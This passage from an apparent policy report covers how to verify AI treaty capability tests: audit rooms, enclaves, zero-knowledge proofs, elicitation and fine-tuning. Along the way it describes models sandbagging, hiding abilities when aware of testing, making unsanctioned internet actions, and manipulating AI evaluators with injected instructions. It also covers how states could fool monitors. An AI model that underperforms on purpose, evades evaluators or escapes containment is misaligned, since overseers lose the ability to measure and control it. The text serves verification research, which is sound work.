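The clusters release a result only if they agree. It leaves through a converter owned by the tested state, which turns the light into an electrical signal and back again, removing any message hidden in its colour or timing. A second splitter returns a copy to the inspecting side's computer, which checks that the state passed the result on unchanged. Cankaya lists three ways for a check to fail:

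- The state can't produce a record that fits the committed hash. This counts as an outright failure by the state.
- The declared model doesn't reproduce the recorded answer. The state may have lied, or there may be a technical fault, so the parties investigate.
- The clusters disagree with one another. Nothing leaves the room, and the parties investigate the clusters.

### What a random sample can catch

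Suppose a model can solve 25 of the 100 tasks in the earlier example, and its state reports 13, the highest score that passes. The state has reported 12 successes as failures. The inspecting side only needs to check the 87 reported failures, because a state under a cap has no reason to invent successes. Repeating 10 of them would catch at least one false result 79% of the time, and repeating 18 would do so 95% of the time.

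Small lies are much harder to catch. If the model can solve 15 tasks, the state has to falsify only two results, and the inspecting side would have to repeat 68 of the 87 reported failures for a 95% chance of finding a false one. The test is short enough that inspectors might as well repeat all 87.

The chosen tasks also have to be repeated from start to finish. In a hacking task that runs to a million tokens, the state could change a single token at the point where the model either gives up or continues. The model itself would generate everything after that from the altered text, so an audit of 1,000 random tokens would have only a 0.1% chance of finding the change.

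An audit can reproduce a test run exactly and still miss that the state picked a run in which the model failed. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a state that tried five seeds would have a 97% chance of finding a failing run, which it could submit and reproduce exactly in the audit. The inspecting side should therefore choose the seeds. The taps would also help, because extra attempts on the monitored servers would appear in the records.

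Running the test in the tested state's own facility reveals the questions to that state, so the inspecting side needs new ones each time. Re-execution doesn't detect a model that its owner trained to fail, because it reproduces deliberate failures as reliably as genuine ones.

The main advantage of re-execution is that it can continue after the test, to check that the model in daily use is the one that passed. The number of checks needed depends on how small a share of cheating the parties want to detect, and hardly at all on the size of the data centre. By the 3/n rule used earlier, 10,000 clean checks would show with 95% confidence that less than 0.03% of the traffic broke the rules. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips handles about 17 billion requests a day, so 0.03% is about five million requests. That may not matter if the treaty is about mass deployment, but it would matter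 a great deal if a few thousand requests to a forbidden model were enough to plan a cyberattack.

Cankaya argues that the odds favour the inspectors because they need to catch a cheating state only once. But the state could rehearse on a copy of the monitoring system and use only methods that had worked reliably. A failed check alone also doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit. Treating every mismatch as a violation would soon make the treaty collapse, but excusing them all would let states pass off cheating as error.

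Nobody has built the complete system. Cankaya invites readers to find mistakes in the draft and lists basic open problems, such as how to install the taps securely and how to power them. The aim is equipment that costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and takes weeks or months to deploy. That schedule looks optimistic for a system that has to resist two intelligence services at once.

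### Why a model rarely gives the same answer twice

Re-execution depends on an honest repeat giving the same output, but ordinary AI systems often give different outputs when a calculation is repeated. The main cause is rounding. A computer that kept only three significant digits would calculate 100 + 0.4 as 100, and adding another 0.4 would still give 100. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and adding that to 100 would give 101. Real chips keep more digits but still round, and to save time they often add numbers in whatever order the parts of a calculation finish, so the result can vary slightly between runs. A tiny difference can change which token the model picks. That token becomes part of the text the model reads next, so two runs that started identically can produce very different text.

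Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to exact repetition and a remedy for each.

| Why the answer can change | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The software makes random choices | Record the seeds and reuse them |
| Some models send a text to different parts of the network depending on what else the chip is processing | Repeat the whole batch of texts together |
| Rounding depends on the order of the additions | Use whole numbers of a fixed precision, or machines that always add in the same order |
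| The hardware cuts off numbers that are too large for the format | Let them wrap around to the bottom of the range, as a car's mileage counter does |
| The two sides round in different ways | Agree on one rounding method |
| The hardware makes an error | Repeat any calculation that gives a large discrepancy |

They judge these remedies relatively straightforward. Hardware errors are also rare. The two studies they cite found, at most, between one and thirty memory errors per billion hours of device operation. Google's training of its first Gemini models shows that machines can repeat very large calculations exactly.

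Converting the weights to whole numbers changes the model, which raises the same problem as the compressed model in the Cambridge enclave experiment.

Cankaya's approach reproduces the model's rounding errors without changing the model. The state records the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and the number of texts in each batch. Only the batch size changes while the model is running, so there is little to record. A program can then reproduce the original order of additions on different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this on Qwen3 4B, using a program not yet designed for speed. Qwen3 4B has about 4 billion weights, so a model with a trillion weights would be about 250 times larger.

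The parties could also accept answers that are statistically close enough. This would take less effort, but any tolerance gives the state some room to alter answers or hide messages in them. For a test that decides whether a country has broken a treaty, exact repetition is worth the extra effort.

### What nuclear inspectors measured

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is a useful precedent for testing a secret object without opening it. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, according to the US State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The ban covered the Soviet SS-20 but not the longer-range SS-25. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* notes that the two missiles had an identical first stage. American negotiators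 worried that an SS-25 canister might conceal an SS-20.

An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 only one, so inspectors could tell them apart by the neutrons the warheads emitted. After considerable discussion, the Soviet Union agreed to let inspectors measure the fast neutrons coming from the closed canister. The inspectors compared their readings with benchmark measurements from a special inspection in the summer of 1989, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*. *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a conference paper from Sandia National Laboratories, describes this as the INF Treaty's only check on the nuclear components. Each country could also station up to 30 resident inspectors at one of the other's missile plants, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

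Later treaties kept the method and addressed the fear that an instrument might do more than it should. The START treaty required the inspecting side to provide one of each instrument for the other side to buy or examine, according to the US State Department's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*. The proposed exchange of laptops for hashing weights would follow the same practice. Under New START, which expired in February 2026, inspectors used neutron detectors to confirm that objects were non-nuclear. In 2018, *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* reported the first use of a new detector model in Russia.

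Some measurements would reveal too much about a warhead's design, so researchers developed information barriers. An information barrier takes the secret measurement, analyses it inside a closed system, and shows the inspector only a yes or a no. Cankaya describes two of these systems, CIVET and TRIS. CIVET analyses detector data with jointly written software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect. TRIS uses custom hardware to analyse a compressed radiation spectrum. The audit room is a much larger information barrier, with AI chips in place of the simple hardware.

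That difference in scale weakens the precedent. According to Cankaya, arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The audit room therefore relies on several computers that check each other.

AI models also differ from warheads. Help Net Security stresses that nuclear inspectors had a physical signal to measure, whereas a model's weights and code give no external sign of how it will behave. A state could try to shield a warhead, but the warhead would emit neutrons at the same rate during an inspection, whereas a model can be trained to behave differently when it is tested. The neutron test only had to distinguish one warhead from three, and inspectors had a known SS-25 for comparison. There is no agreed reference model just below a capability limit. An inspector who smuggled out the weights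 would also have the model itself, whereas a stolen neutron count would not give them a missile.

### An AI evaluator built by both sides

An information barrier can only give yes-or-no answers to questions that a program can answer. Spotting cheating in a long hacking attempt takes judgement, and METR relies on human reviewers for this. Scher and Thiergart propose that the two sides jointly build an "evaluations bot" to do this work instead. This AI system would work with the secret weights, run the experiments, and output only the final result. It could examine the model as closely as a foreign expert could, including by training it further, without the risk that an expert would later disclose what they had learned.

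The evaluator would run in one of the rooms described above. Each side could hash the evaluator's weights after the joint training and check the hash before every test, as it does for the model under test. Both sides should also limit the format of the evaluator's answer. Cankaya describes Agentic Witnessing, a protocol in which an AI auditor reads private files and can return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".

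A matching hash doesn't prove that the evaluator is fair. If one side had secretly trained it to pass any model that used a certain phrase, the hash would still match. Training the evaluator in a data centre that both sides trust, using data and code that both have approved, would reduce this risk, though a small amount of poisoned data might escape notice.

A worse problem is that the AI evaluator has to read text written by the model it is judging. The tested state trained that model and could have taught it to write instructions that trick the evaluator into reporting a failure. Scher and Thiergart say that evaluators would need to become more resistant to such manipulation, and estimated in 2024 that AI systems able to do this kind of confidential work were one to four years away. For now, an evaluator would be most useful for flagging suspicious runs in a trusted data centre, with a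 few human reviewers making the decision. If the evaluator made the decision, the treaty would depend on an AI system that both governments had good reason to attack.

### Keeping the model in

The facility also has to contain the model, particularly when the test involves breaking into computers. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that AI agents took 19 unsanctioned internet actions in 10 of 122 test runs. In a treaty test, both governments would be responsible if the model attacked a hospital or a bank from the test site.

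The testing room should have no internet connection, and the target network should be inside it, as in an enclave. The parties can protect the computers that calculate the hashes and the score with a one-way link that carries the model's output to them and nothing back. The software that reads the output could still be attacked, so it should be as simple as the scoring allows.

A closed room may still leak through radio waves or the power line, which Cankaya considers the fastest hidden channels. Using jamming and filters to reduce these leaks to less than a few kilobits per second is much easier than eliminating them. At one kilobit per second, copying out a model with a trillion 8-bit weights would take more than 250 years. But that rate is enough to send commands to an accomplice outside, or for an operator's hidden device to pass on test questions. The rooms are small, possibly holding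 as few as three server racks, so Cankaya expects the parties could guard them far more strictly than a whole data centre.

Someone also has to be able to stop the test if the model starts to break out. If only the tested state had that power, it could halt any task its model was about to solve. In a hacking test, the treaty could count a task stopped because of a breakout attempt as solved, since breaking out is itself hacking. The inspecting side might then try to raise the score with false alarms, so the rule should apply only when the recorded traffic confirms the attempt.

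## Proving a test score by cryptography alone

Each government has to trust the chip's manufacturer if the test runs in an enclave, or the people who control the doors if it runs in a guarded room. A cryptographic proof would let the tested state run the test unobserved on its own computers and send the other side a file that anyone can check on an ordinary processor.

### What a zero-knowledge proof is

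A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a woman claims to know the combination of a safe. You write a word on a slip of paper, push it through a slot in the safe's door and turn your back. If she then tells you the word, she can almost certainly open the safe, but you have learned nothing about the combination.

Proofs about calculations also depend on a challenge that the prover couldn't prepare for. A language model multiplies large tables of numbers. Suppose the prover claims that multiplying two of them, A and B, each with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, gives a third table, M. Recalculating M the ordinary way takes a trillion multiplications. The verifier can instead pick a random column of 10,000 numbers, v, and check that A(Bv) = Mv, which takes 300 million. If both sides keep only remainders after division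 by a prime number p, a wrong M passes with a probability of at most 1/p, and p can be over two billion.

The verifier in this example sees all three tables. A zero-knowledge system hides them behind commitments and masks the few values it has to reveal. The prover can also derive the random challenge by hashing its own commitments, so no inspector has to be present and a third country can check the proof years later.

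### The statement to be proved

Let C be the commitment to the weights W, and D the commitment to the questions and their answer keys, Q, with a random string u added. The tested state has to prove that it knows W, Q and u such that

Com(W) = C, Com(Q, u) = D, s = Σ G(q_i, F(W, q_i, z_i)) for i from 1 to 100, and s ≤ 13.

Com is the commitment function and F is the agreed program that runs the model on question q_i. The seed z_i fixes the model's random choices, and G returns 1 if the answer solves the task and 0 otherwise. Everyone can see C, D, F, G, the seeds and the pass mark of 13. The verifier doesn't see the weights, the questions, the model's answers or the score s.

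South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) described an early version of this statement, with secret weights and public questions, in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. They note that a proof in their system also reveals the model's general architecture.

### From the weights to a pass

The state first commits to its weights in a form that later proofs can use efficiently, usually a Merkle tree. It encodes the weights, cuts the result into blocks and hashes each one, then hashes the hashes in pairs until one hash remains. It can later show that a few randomly chosen blocks belong to the tree without hashing the whole file again. If a treaty is expected to use proofs, it should require such a tree from the start, because a single hash of the whole file doesn't allow this.

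Next, the state writes the model's computation as equations between whole numbers, called arithmetic constraints. A multiplication becomes x · w = y. Dividing y by 256 and rounding down becomes y = 256a + b, with a check that b lies between 0 and 255. For more complicated functions, the state shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

These equations hold only up to multiples of p, which a dishonest prover could exploit. If p were 7, the product 3 × 4 would leave a remainder of 5, so the prover could pass off 5 as the answer. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system that prevents this by also proving that the numbers are too small to reach p. For 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion weights, the prover has to commit to about 600 billion numbers and make 700 billion table lookups.

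South and colleagues needed a separate proof for every token the model generated. Newer systems can cover a whole reply with one proof, because running the model once over the finished reply recalculates its prediction at every position. The proof must also show that each token follows from the prediction and the seed, and that the reply stopped where the model would have stopped.

Sending the 100 proofs in a bundle would expose the model's answers. South and colleagues describe a further proof, which shows that all the others are valid and use the same weights, and that their results add up to s. To keep s secret as well, the state proves that 13 − s fits in four binary digits. A score of 14 gives −1, which becomes p − 1 and needs 31 digits, so the proof fails. A similar range check could show that the score lies between 14 and 27, the zone that calls for a retest.

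A state whose model scored above the limit couldn't produce the proof, so the treaty should count a missing proof as a failure once a deadline has passed.

### The largest models proved so far

In 2024, the largest language model for which South and colleagues reported a proof had 250,000 weights. By November 2026, the largest with a reported proof appears to be Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with about 400 billion weights. Solberg reports that Anthropic proved Maverick's answers on one H100 GPU, using a system called FlashProve.

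| | South and colleagues | Solberg's Sable | Anthropic's FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | nanoGPT | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick |
| Weights | 250,000 | 32.5 billion | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion |
| Text covered in one run | One prediction | 4,096 tokens | 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens |
| Proving time | 2,781 seconds | 92.5 seconds | 223 seconds |
| Time per token of text | 2,781 seconds | 0.023 seconds | 0.009 seconds |
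| Proof size | 0.7 MB | 141 MB | 18.8 MB per prompt |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Yes |

Proving times per token can be misleading. By default, FlashProve checks only the one token that follows each prompt, so it takes about 9 seconds per token checked. Estimates for older systems vary even more. *DiFR* (2025) repeats a calculation that zkLLM, a system from 2024, would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a model with 13 billion weights. That calculation assumes 803 seconds for each token, whereas Solberg divides the same 803 seconds among 2,048 tokens.

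Cryptographic proof is still far slower than running the model in an enclave, which adds a few per cent to the running time. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a reply as to compute it. Cankaya's monitoring design repeats calculations in a guarded room and keeps proofs of this kind only as a fallback.

### What a 100-question test would cost

FlashProve could cover 100 multiple-choice questions with one-token answers in five runs, taking about 19 minutes on one GPU after a one-time 39-minute commitment. The proofs would fill about 1.9 gigabytes. For 100 questions with 4,096 tokens of text each, Sable would take 2.6 hours and cost $6.40, based on Solberg's calculation of 6.4 cents per proof. Checking those proofs would take about half an hour on one processor core.

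The million-token hacking tasks are much harder to prove. If the model worked in separate stretches of 16,384 tokens, the longest that Solberg proved, proving 100 tasks would take about 28 days on one GPU and cost about $1,700. But if it kept nothing from one stretch to the next, the model might fail tasks it could otherwise solve. If it kept the whole session in context, proving time would rise with the square of the session's length. Extrapolating from Solberg's timings gives about eight days of GPU time per task, or $50,000 for the whole test. A government could afford that, but Sable runs out of memory at 32,000 tokens, so proving a million-token session would need a new design.

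These systems also lack features that a treaty needs. FlashProve doesn't check how the model made its random choices, and it accepts replies that were cut short, so a state under a cap could stop its model just before it solved a task and the proof would still pass. Sable checks both the random choices and the stopping point, but it isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a model's weights. One 100-question test would produce only 0.5% of that number, but regular checks on a model in daily use would soon reach it. Sable's proof that combines the others is also unfinished.

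In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) generate cryptographic proofs for whole replies from Google's Gemma 3, a family of fairly small models, at about 86 tokens a minute. The start-up Attestable claims 53 tokens a second for the much larger Gemma 4 31B, but outsiders could not repeat the measurement as of 12 August, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

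### Proving a copy that differs from the original

Ordinary AI models calculate with rounded decimals, so Sable and FlashProve first convert them to a version that uses whole numbers. In Solberg's tests, the converted Qwen model's most likely next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. It scored 81.8% on MMLU, against 83.2% for the original. The lower score would help the tested state stay under a capability limit. The simplest remedy is to make the whole-number version the declared model and require the state to use it everywhere. In Solberg's tests, it ran as fast as a common 8-bit format for a single user, and at 79% of the speed for 32 users at once.

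In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) proposes leaving the model unchanged and proving only randomly chosen parts of its calculations. With the default settings, a cheat could alter just under half of the computation or of the output tokens and still pass. Song designed these settings to catch companies that secretly serve a cheaper model, and they don't suit a hacking test, in which one altered token can decide whether the model gives up. Lowering the share that could be altered to 10% would take about 6.6 times as much proving work.

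*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes another sampling check, which cuts proving time for a 7-billion-weight model from 388 seconds to a few milliseconds. But each proof has to include some of the model's weights, so the method can't be used here.

### Why a proof can't hide the questions

A zero-knowledge proof hides the prover's secrets from the verifier. In a treaty test, the verifier also has a secret, the questions, and the tested state has to read them to run its model on them. South and colleagues suggest identifying a private set of questions by its hash, but whoever makes the proof still needs the questions themselves. A proof alone therefore protects the weights from the inspecting side and the questions from third countries, but it doesn't hide the questions from the tested state.

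The parties could accept that the state sees the questions and use each question only once, as they would under re-execution. The state would commit to its weights and code before the inspecting side revealed the questions and chose the seeds, but it would still learn what its rival tests for.

### Computing on divided or encrypted data

Secure multi-party computation would keep both the weights and the test questions secret. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) defines it as a joint calculation on private inputs in which no party learns more about the others' inputs than the result reveals. The state would split its weights, and the inspecting side would split its questions, into pieces held by several computers, using secret sharing as TeeDAO does. The computers would have to exchange messages for every multiplication.

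*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) attributes much of the overhead to those messages. PUMA, a multi-party system that *FESC* (2026) cites, runs a model with 7 billion weights in five minutes, according to the title of its paper. At five minutes per answer, 100 multiple-choice questions would take more than eight hours, and longer answers would take much longer.

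Rival states would also need a protocol that stays secure when a participant cheats, since many are secure only if everyone follows the instructions. Mosformer, a 2025 framework listed in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (2026), offers this for three parties. Three-party systems are usually secure only if no two parties combine their pieces, so the two governments would have to find a third party that neither could persuade to collude. The computers would also have to check the weights against C during the calculation, or the state being tested could supply a weaker model.

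The alternative is fully homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate on encrypted data without decrypting them. The inspecting side would encrypt its questions, the state would run its model on them, and only the inspecting side could decrypt the answers. Systems of this kind are still small:

- Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, ran a model with 8 billion weights on one H100, with an input of 128 tokens.
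- *Cerium* (2025) covers the same model and input length. Its developers could check the answers only with multiple-choice questions that came without worked examples, because standard tests need more tokens.
- *ENSI* (2025) handles inputs of 2,048 tokens, but with a model of only 700 million weights.

The usual MMLU prompt, with five worked examples, averages about 700 tokens in Solberg's sample, so even an academic quiz exceeds the 128-token limit.

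Encryption also doesn't show which model the state ran. Proving the encrypted calculation would add more computation to an already slow process. A check that might take less computation is to have the state prove its model's answers to some public questions, then mix the same questions, encrypted, into the secret test. The state couldn't tell them apart from the others, and a weaker substitute model would probably answer some of them differently.

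### What a proof settles

With a sound proof, neither government has to trust a chip maker, the owner of the test machine or the guards, but both have to trust the equations and the program that checks them. Both can study the equations in advance, which they can't do with a chip's closed firmware. Solberg's checker rejects two forged calculations that would have passed under slightly looser equations. According to Solberg, Anthropic has a computer-checked proof that FlashProve's protocol is sound but has only tested the programs that carry out the protocol.

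In tasks that use tools, the proof can show that a model typed certain commands after receiving certain replies, but not that the replies were genuine. If the task is to break into a network, the state could feed its model a false "connection refused" message and then correctly prove that the model gave up. Song explicitly excludes the truth of tool outputs from FlashProve-Next's guarantees. Proving the network's software as well would take a lot of computation, and South and colleagues found it much harder to prove that code written by a model works than to prove a multiple-choice answer.

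The inspecting side could instead run the target network itself and sign each reply. The model would run at normal speed, and the state would prove its side of the exchange afterwards, an approach South and colleagues call "predict, then prove". The weights would stay with the state, but the inspecting side would see every command the model sent.

The proof also doesn't show that the tasks measure the ability named in the treaty. Like re-execution, it can't detect a model that its owner trained to fail. Song does not try to detect a model that cuts its own reasoning short.

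## Making sure the model is tested at full ability

An enclave, a guarded room or a cryptographic proof can establish that the declared model produced a particular score. But if the examiners prompted the model badly or left out tools it needed, the score will be too low, and a model over the limit may pass. Elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability, therefore matters as much to a treaty test as the security around it.

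Under a capability limit, a test score that is too low is a bigger problem than one that is too high, and the tested state has no reason to point out examiners' mistakes that lower its score. Companies that publish test results usually worry about scores that are too high. Google DeepMind (2026), for example, presented its double-blind pilot as a defence against benchmark contamination, in which a model has already seen the questions.

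### Why a model scores below its ability

Examiners may not know how to use the model well. Its developer has spent months learning which instructions work and how to divide up a long task, while a foreign team with a week has to guess. The model can also perform better with tools such as a terminal, which lets it run the code it has written, read the error message and fix the code instead of having to get everything right the first time.

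Limits on time and computing also lower scores. If a break-in usually takes a model two million tokens, a limit of one million will make it fail nearly every time. A limit set in hours lowers scores further in an enclave, because the model runs more slowly there. The parties should set limits in tokens or steps, and slow the clocks in the target network to match the model's slower speed.

Safety training also lowers scores, because developers train commercial models to refuse dangerous requests and a refusal counts as a failed task. In the earlier example, the treaty limit is 20% and a model passes if it solves at most 13 of 100 tasks. A model that could solve 40% of the tasks but refuses three-quarters of them would solve about 10% and pass 88% of the time.

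These losses multiply. Suppose weak prompting removes a fifth of a model's successes, missing tools remove a third of the rest, and refusals remove a quarter of what remains. The examiners then see only 40% of the model's ability, so a model with a true success rate of 25% scores about 10%. It would pass about 12% of the time even under the stricter pass mark of 6, which allowed for examiners who bring out only 60% of a model's ability.

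A model can also fail on purpose. Its developer may have trained it to do badly on certain subjects, or it may underperform without being trained to, for example because it treats a high score as a threat to its goals. Researchers have demonstrated both in controlled experiments. Deliberate training by the developer is the more obvious worry for a treaty, but underperformance the developer didn't intend could mislead the tested state as well as the inspectors.

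### Which access solves which problem

Evaluators call a test black-box if they can only send the model text and read its replies, and white-box if they can examine and alter its internals. Grey-box access is somewhere in between. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that developers, evaluators and policymakers adopt these three levels of access as shared tiers, and that security concerns should not block tests that are critical to safety.

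Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time. They define three levels of access, AL1 to AL3, and argue that tests miss fewer dangerous abilities when access is wider. They note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access without defining the term. A treaty with the same wording would let the tested state decide what was appropriate, so the parties should list the access they need for each problem.

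| Cause of a low score | Access that helps | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Poor prompting | Practice tasks, time with the model, and the developer's own instructions | The state withholds its best methods |
| Missing tools | The state's own agent software, and freedom to add to it | The examiners overlook a useful tool |
| Too little time or computing | A budget that the examiners raise until the score stops rising | The score levels off, then rises again with a much larger budget |
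| Refusals | A version without refusal training, or fine-tuning that removes refusals | The version supplied is weaker than the declared model |
| The developer trained the model to fail | Fine-tuning on similar tasks, and training records | The developer trained the model to resist fine-tuning |
| The model underperforms by itself | Fine-tuning, and readings of internal activations | The readings miss it |

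A version without refusals has different weights from the declared model, and therefore a different hash, so the state could supply a weaker model under that label. The examiners could compare the two versions on harmless tasks of similar difficulty, where neither should refuse, and investigate if the version without refusals did worse. They could also avoid the problem by fine-tuning the declared model themselves to remove its refusals.

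### How much better elicitation raises scores

Some of the clearest figures on elicitation come from hacking puzzles called capture-the-flag exercises. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, late 2024) reported solving 95% of a set of high-school-level puzzles using ordinary prompting, tools and repeated attempts. Two earlier teams had reported 29% and 72% on the same set. The teams used different models, so better elicitation explains only part of the difference. Still, anyone who had relied on the 29% result would have badly underestimated what AI could soon do.

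Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured the effect more directly in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*. With eight hours on one H100 GPU and no outside help, they improved an agent's performance on the same kind of puzzle by more than 40% relative to its starting point. That much computing costs about $20 at the rental price used for Solberg's proof costs. If a treaty test missed a gain of this size, a model that measured 15% would really be at 21%, just over the limit, and would pass about 35% of the time.

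The 40% figure came from easy puzzles and a modest agent, and developers of leading models have probably already made many of the low-effort improvements. But the experiment suggests that examiners in a treaty test should put in at least as much effort as someone with the weights could in an afternoon.

### Fine-tuning without taking the weights

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on examples of a particular kind of task. The examiners need the weights for this, but they can do it inside the enclave:

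1. The enclave loads the declared weights and checks their hash.
2. The inspecting side sends in worked examples, which must be different from the test questions.
3. A training program that both sides have approved adjusts the weights.
4. The enclave runs the test on the adjusted model.
5. The signed result lists the hashes of the declared weights, the examples and the training program, along with the score.

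Nobody can recover the adjusted weights once the enclave stops.

In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026), who both work for Tinfoil, measured how much this slows training. They fine-tuned models of 31 billion and 70 billion weights. The enclave reduced training speed by 18% and 21% respectively for full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, and by 32% and 30% for LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. They attribute the slowdown to the exchange of data and commands between the GPU and the CPU, which takes longer in an enclave, while the GPU still calculates at full speed. LoRA involves much of the same communication but less calculation, so the delay is a larger share of the total time. At the largest reduction, a two-day fine-tuning job would take about three days. They ran each setup only once with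 the enclave and once without, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

The tested state could object that fine-tuning teaches abilities as well as revealing them. If examiners trained a harmless model on thousands of worked examples of network break-ins, it might learn to carry them out, and the state would fail the test because of its rival's training. One safeguard is to fine-tune a reference model, known to lack the ability, on the same examples. If the reference model also exceeded the limit, the examples would be teaching the ability rather than revealing it.

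The treaty could avoid most of this dispute by limiting what a model can do after a fixed amount of fine-tuning, such as 1,000 examples and 100 GPU-hours. A state that holds the weights can fine-tune them at any time, so an ability it could add in a day is nearly as worrying as one the model already has. The parties would have to agree on the amount in advance, because almost any large model might eventually exceed the limit with unlimited training.

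### Detecting a model that fails on purpose

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. A red team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a blue team could not reliably identify which ones. Methods based only on the models' answers failed, and those that used internal activations seemed promising at first but proved vulnerable to the red team's training.

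Fine-tuning worked much better. Training on a single correct example of the task consistently brought out the full performance of models that had been holding back. It sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a higher score after fine-tuning did not prove that a model had been holding back.

That ambiguity matters less for a treaty than for an investigation. Examiners checking a capability limit need to know what the model can do, and often don't need to know why it scored low at first. If it solves 5 tasks before fine-tuning and 35 after, it is over the limit whether or not the state trained it to fail. The result is only modestly reassuring, though, because the exercise involved five models and a red team with ordinary research resources. A state with months to prepare could try to make its model resist fine-tuning.

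If the treaty also punished deliberate deception, the examiners would need a much more accurate detector. Suppose 1 in 20 declared models is sandbagging, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of honest models. Of every 1,000 models, it would flag 45 that are sandbagging and 95 that are honest, so only 32% of its flags would be correct. A flag from this detector would justify more fine-tuning and a longer test, but not sanctions.

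Examiners could also look at how the developer trained the model. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that testing the finished model will not be enough to assess scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. It proposes that outside assessors also study the later stages of training, including the training examples, reward signals and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training).

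Testing earlier checkpoints would also help against a dishonest developer. If a checkpoint from March solves 40 hacking tasks and the final model from May solves 8, the state has to explain the drop. Safety training might be the cause, in which case the records should show it. The state could delete the stronger checkpoint, so the treaty would have to require it to publish a hash of each checkpoint when saving it and to produce any checkpoint the inspectors chose. These measures would not help against a second model trained in secret.

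### A glass box instead of a copy of the weights

Each layer of a model turns the text it is processing into long lists of numbers called activations. Examiners can use these to look for knowledge that the model's answers don't reveal. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to activations because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Some models' written reasoning mentions a suspected test, but other models may have the same suspicion without writing it down.

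Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, describe what access different tests need and look for ways to provide it safely. They prefer evaluators to work at the developer's site but consider this unfeasible at present. Pour Demain, the Brussels think tank where Tlaie works, has since developed an alternative. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* calls it a "de facto glass-box" evaluation, because examiners would see selected parts of the model's internal workings without receiving a copy of the weights. It combines an enclave, an interface for requesting measurements, and a filter on everything that leaves.

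According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, the design allows four kinds of measurement:

- Activation capture records the activations at chosen layers.
- Representation steering changes them while the model runs, to see how its behaviour changes. Apollo Research notes that testers did this with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model.
- Expert-routing analysis applies to models that send each token through only some of their sub-networks, called experts, and shows which ones a question activates.
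- Input gradients measure how strongly each part of the prompt affects the answer. They could reveal that an apparently irrelevant phrase was causing the model to fail.

Suppose examiners suspect that a model can recognise a certain type of software flaw but answers as if it can't. They could submit 2,000 pieces of code, half of them with the flaw, and have the interface record the activations at one layer. A small program inside the enclave, called a probe, would learn to tell flawed code from sound code using 1,000 of the recordings, and then be tested on the other 1,000. If the probe was right 95% of the time and the model's own answers were no better than guessing, the model would probably contain information that it left out of its answers. The examiners should run the same probe on a weak reference model to check that it hadn't just learned some superficial difference between the two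 sets of code. Even a convincing result would show only that the model can detect the flaw, while the treaty might limit the ability to exploit it.

In this example, only the probe's accuracy needs to leave the enclave. The filter, which the paper calls a governed egress pipeline, is meant to limit what the examiners can take out, since raw activations can reveal information about the weights. For a treaty, both sides could agree in advance on the form of each answer, the number of requests and the precision of the figures. The tested state would want to approve each type of measurement, but it shouldn't be able to veto a particular request after seeing which layer or subject the examiners had chosen, because it could then block the requests most likely to catch it cheating.

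The paper describes three ways to deploy the facility, each dividing trust differently, so that more developers might find one they can accept. In tests between governments, the case for letting the tested state host the machines is stronger with this kind of test than with an ordinary one, because the examiners' requests give a spy more chances to extract information about the model.

According to the paper, the underlying confidential-computing hardware and software are ready for production use. The interface and the rest of the evaluation layer have a concrete design but still need to be built and tested, and the paper proposes starting with a small pilot facility.

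### The trial on GLM-5.1

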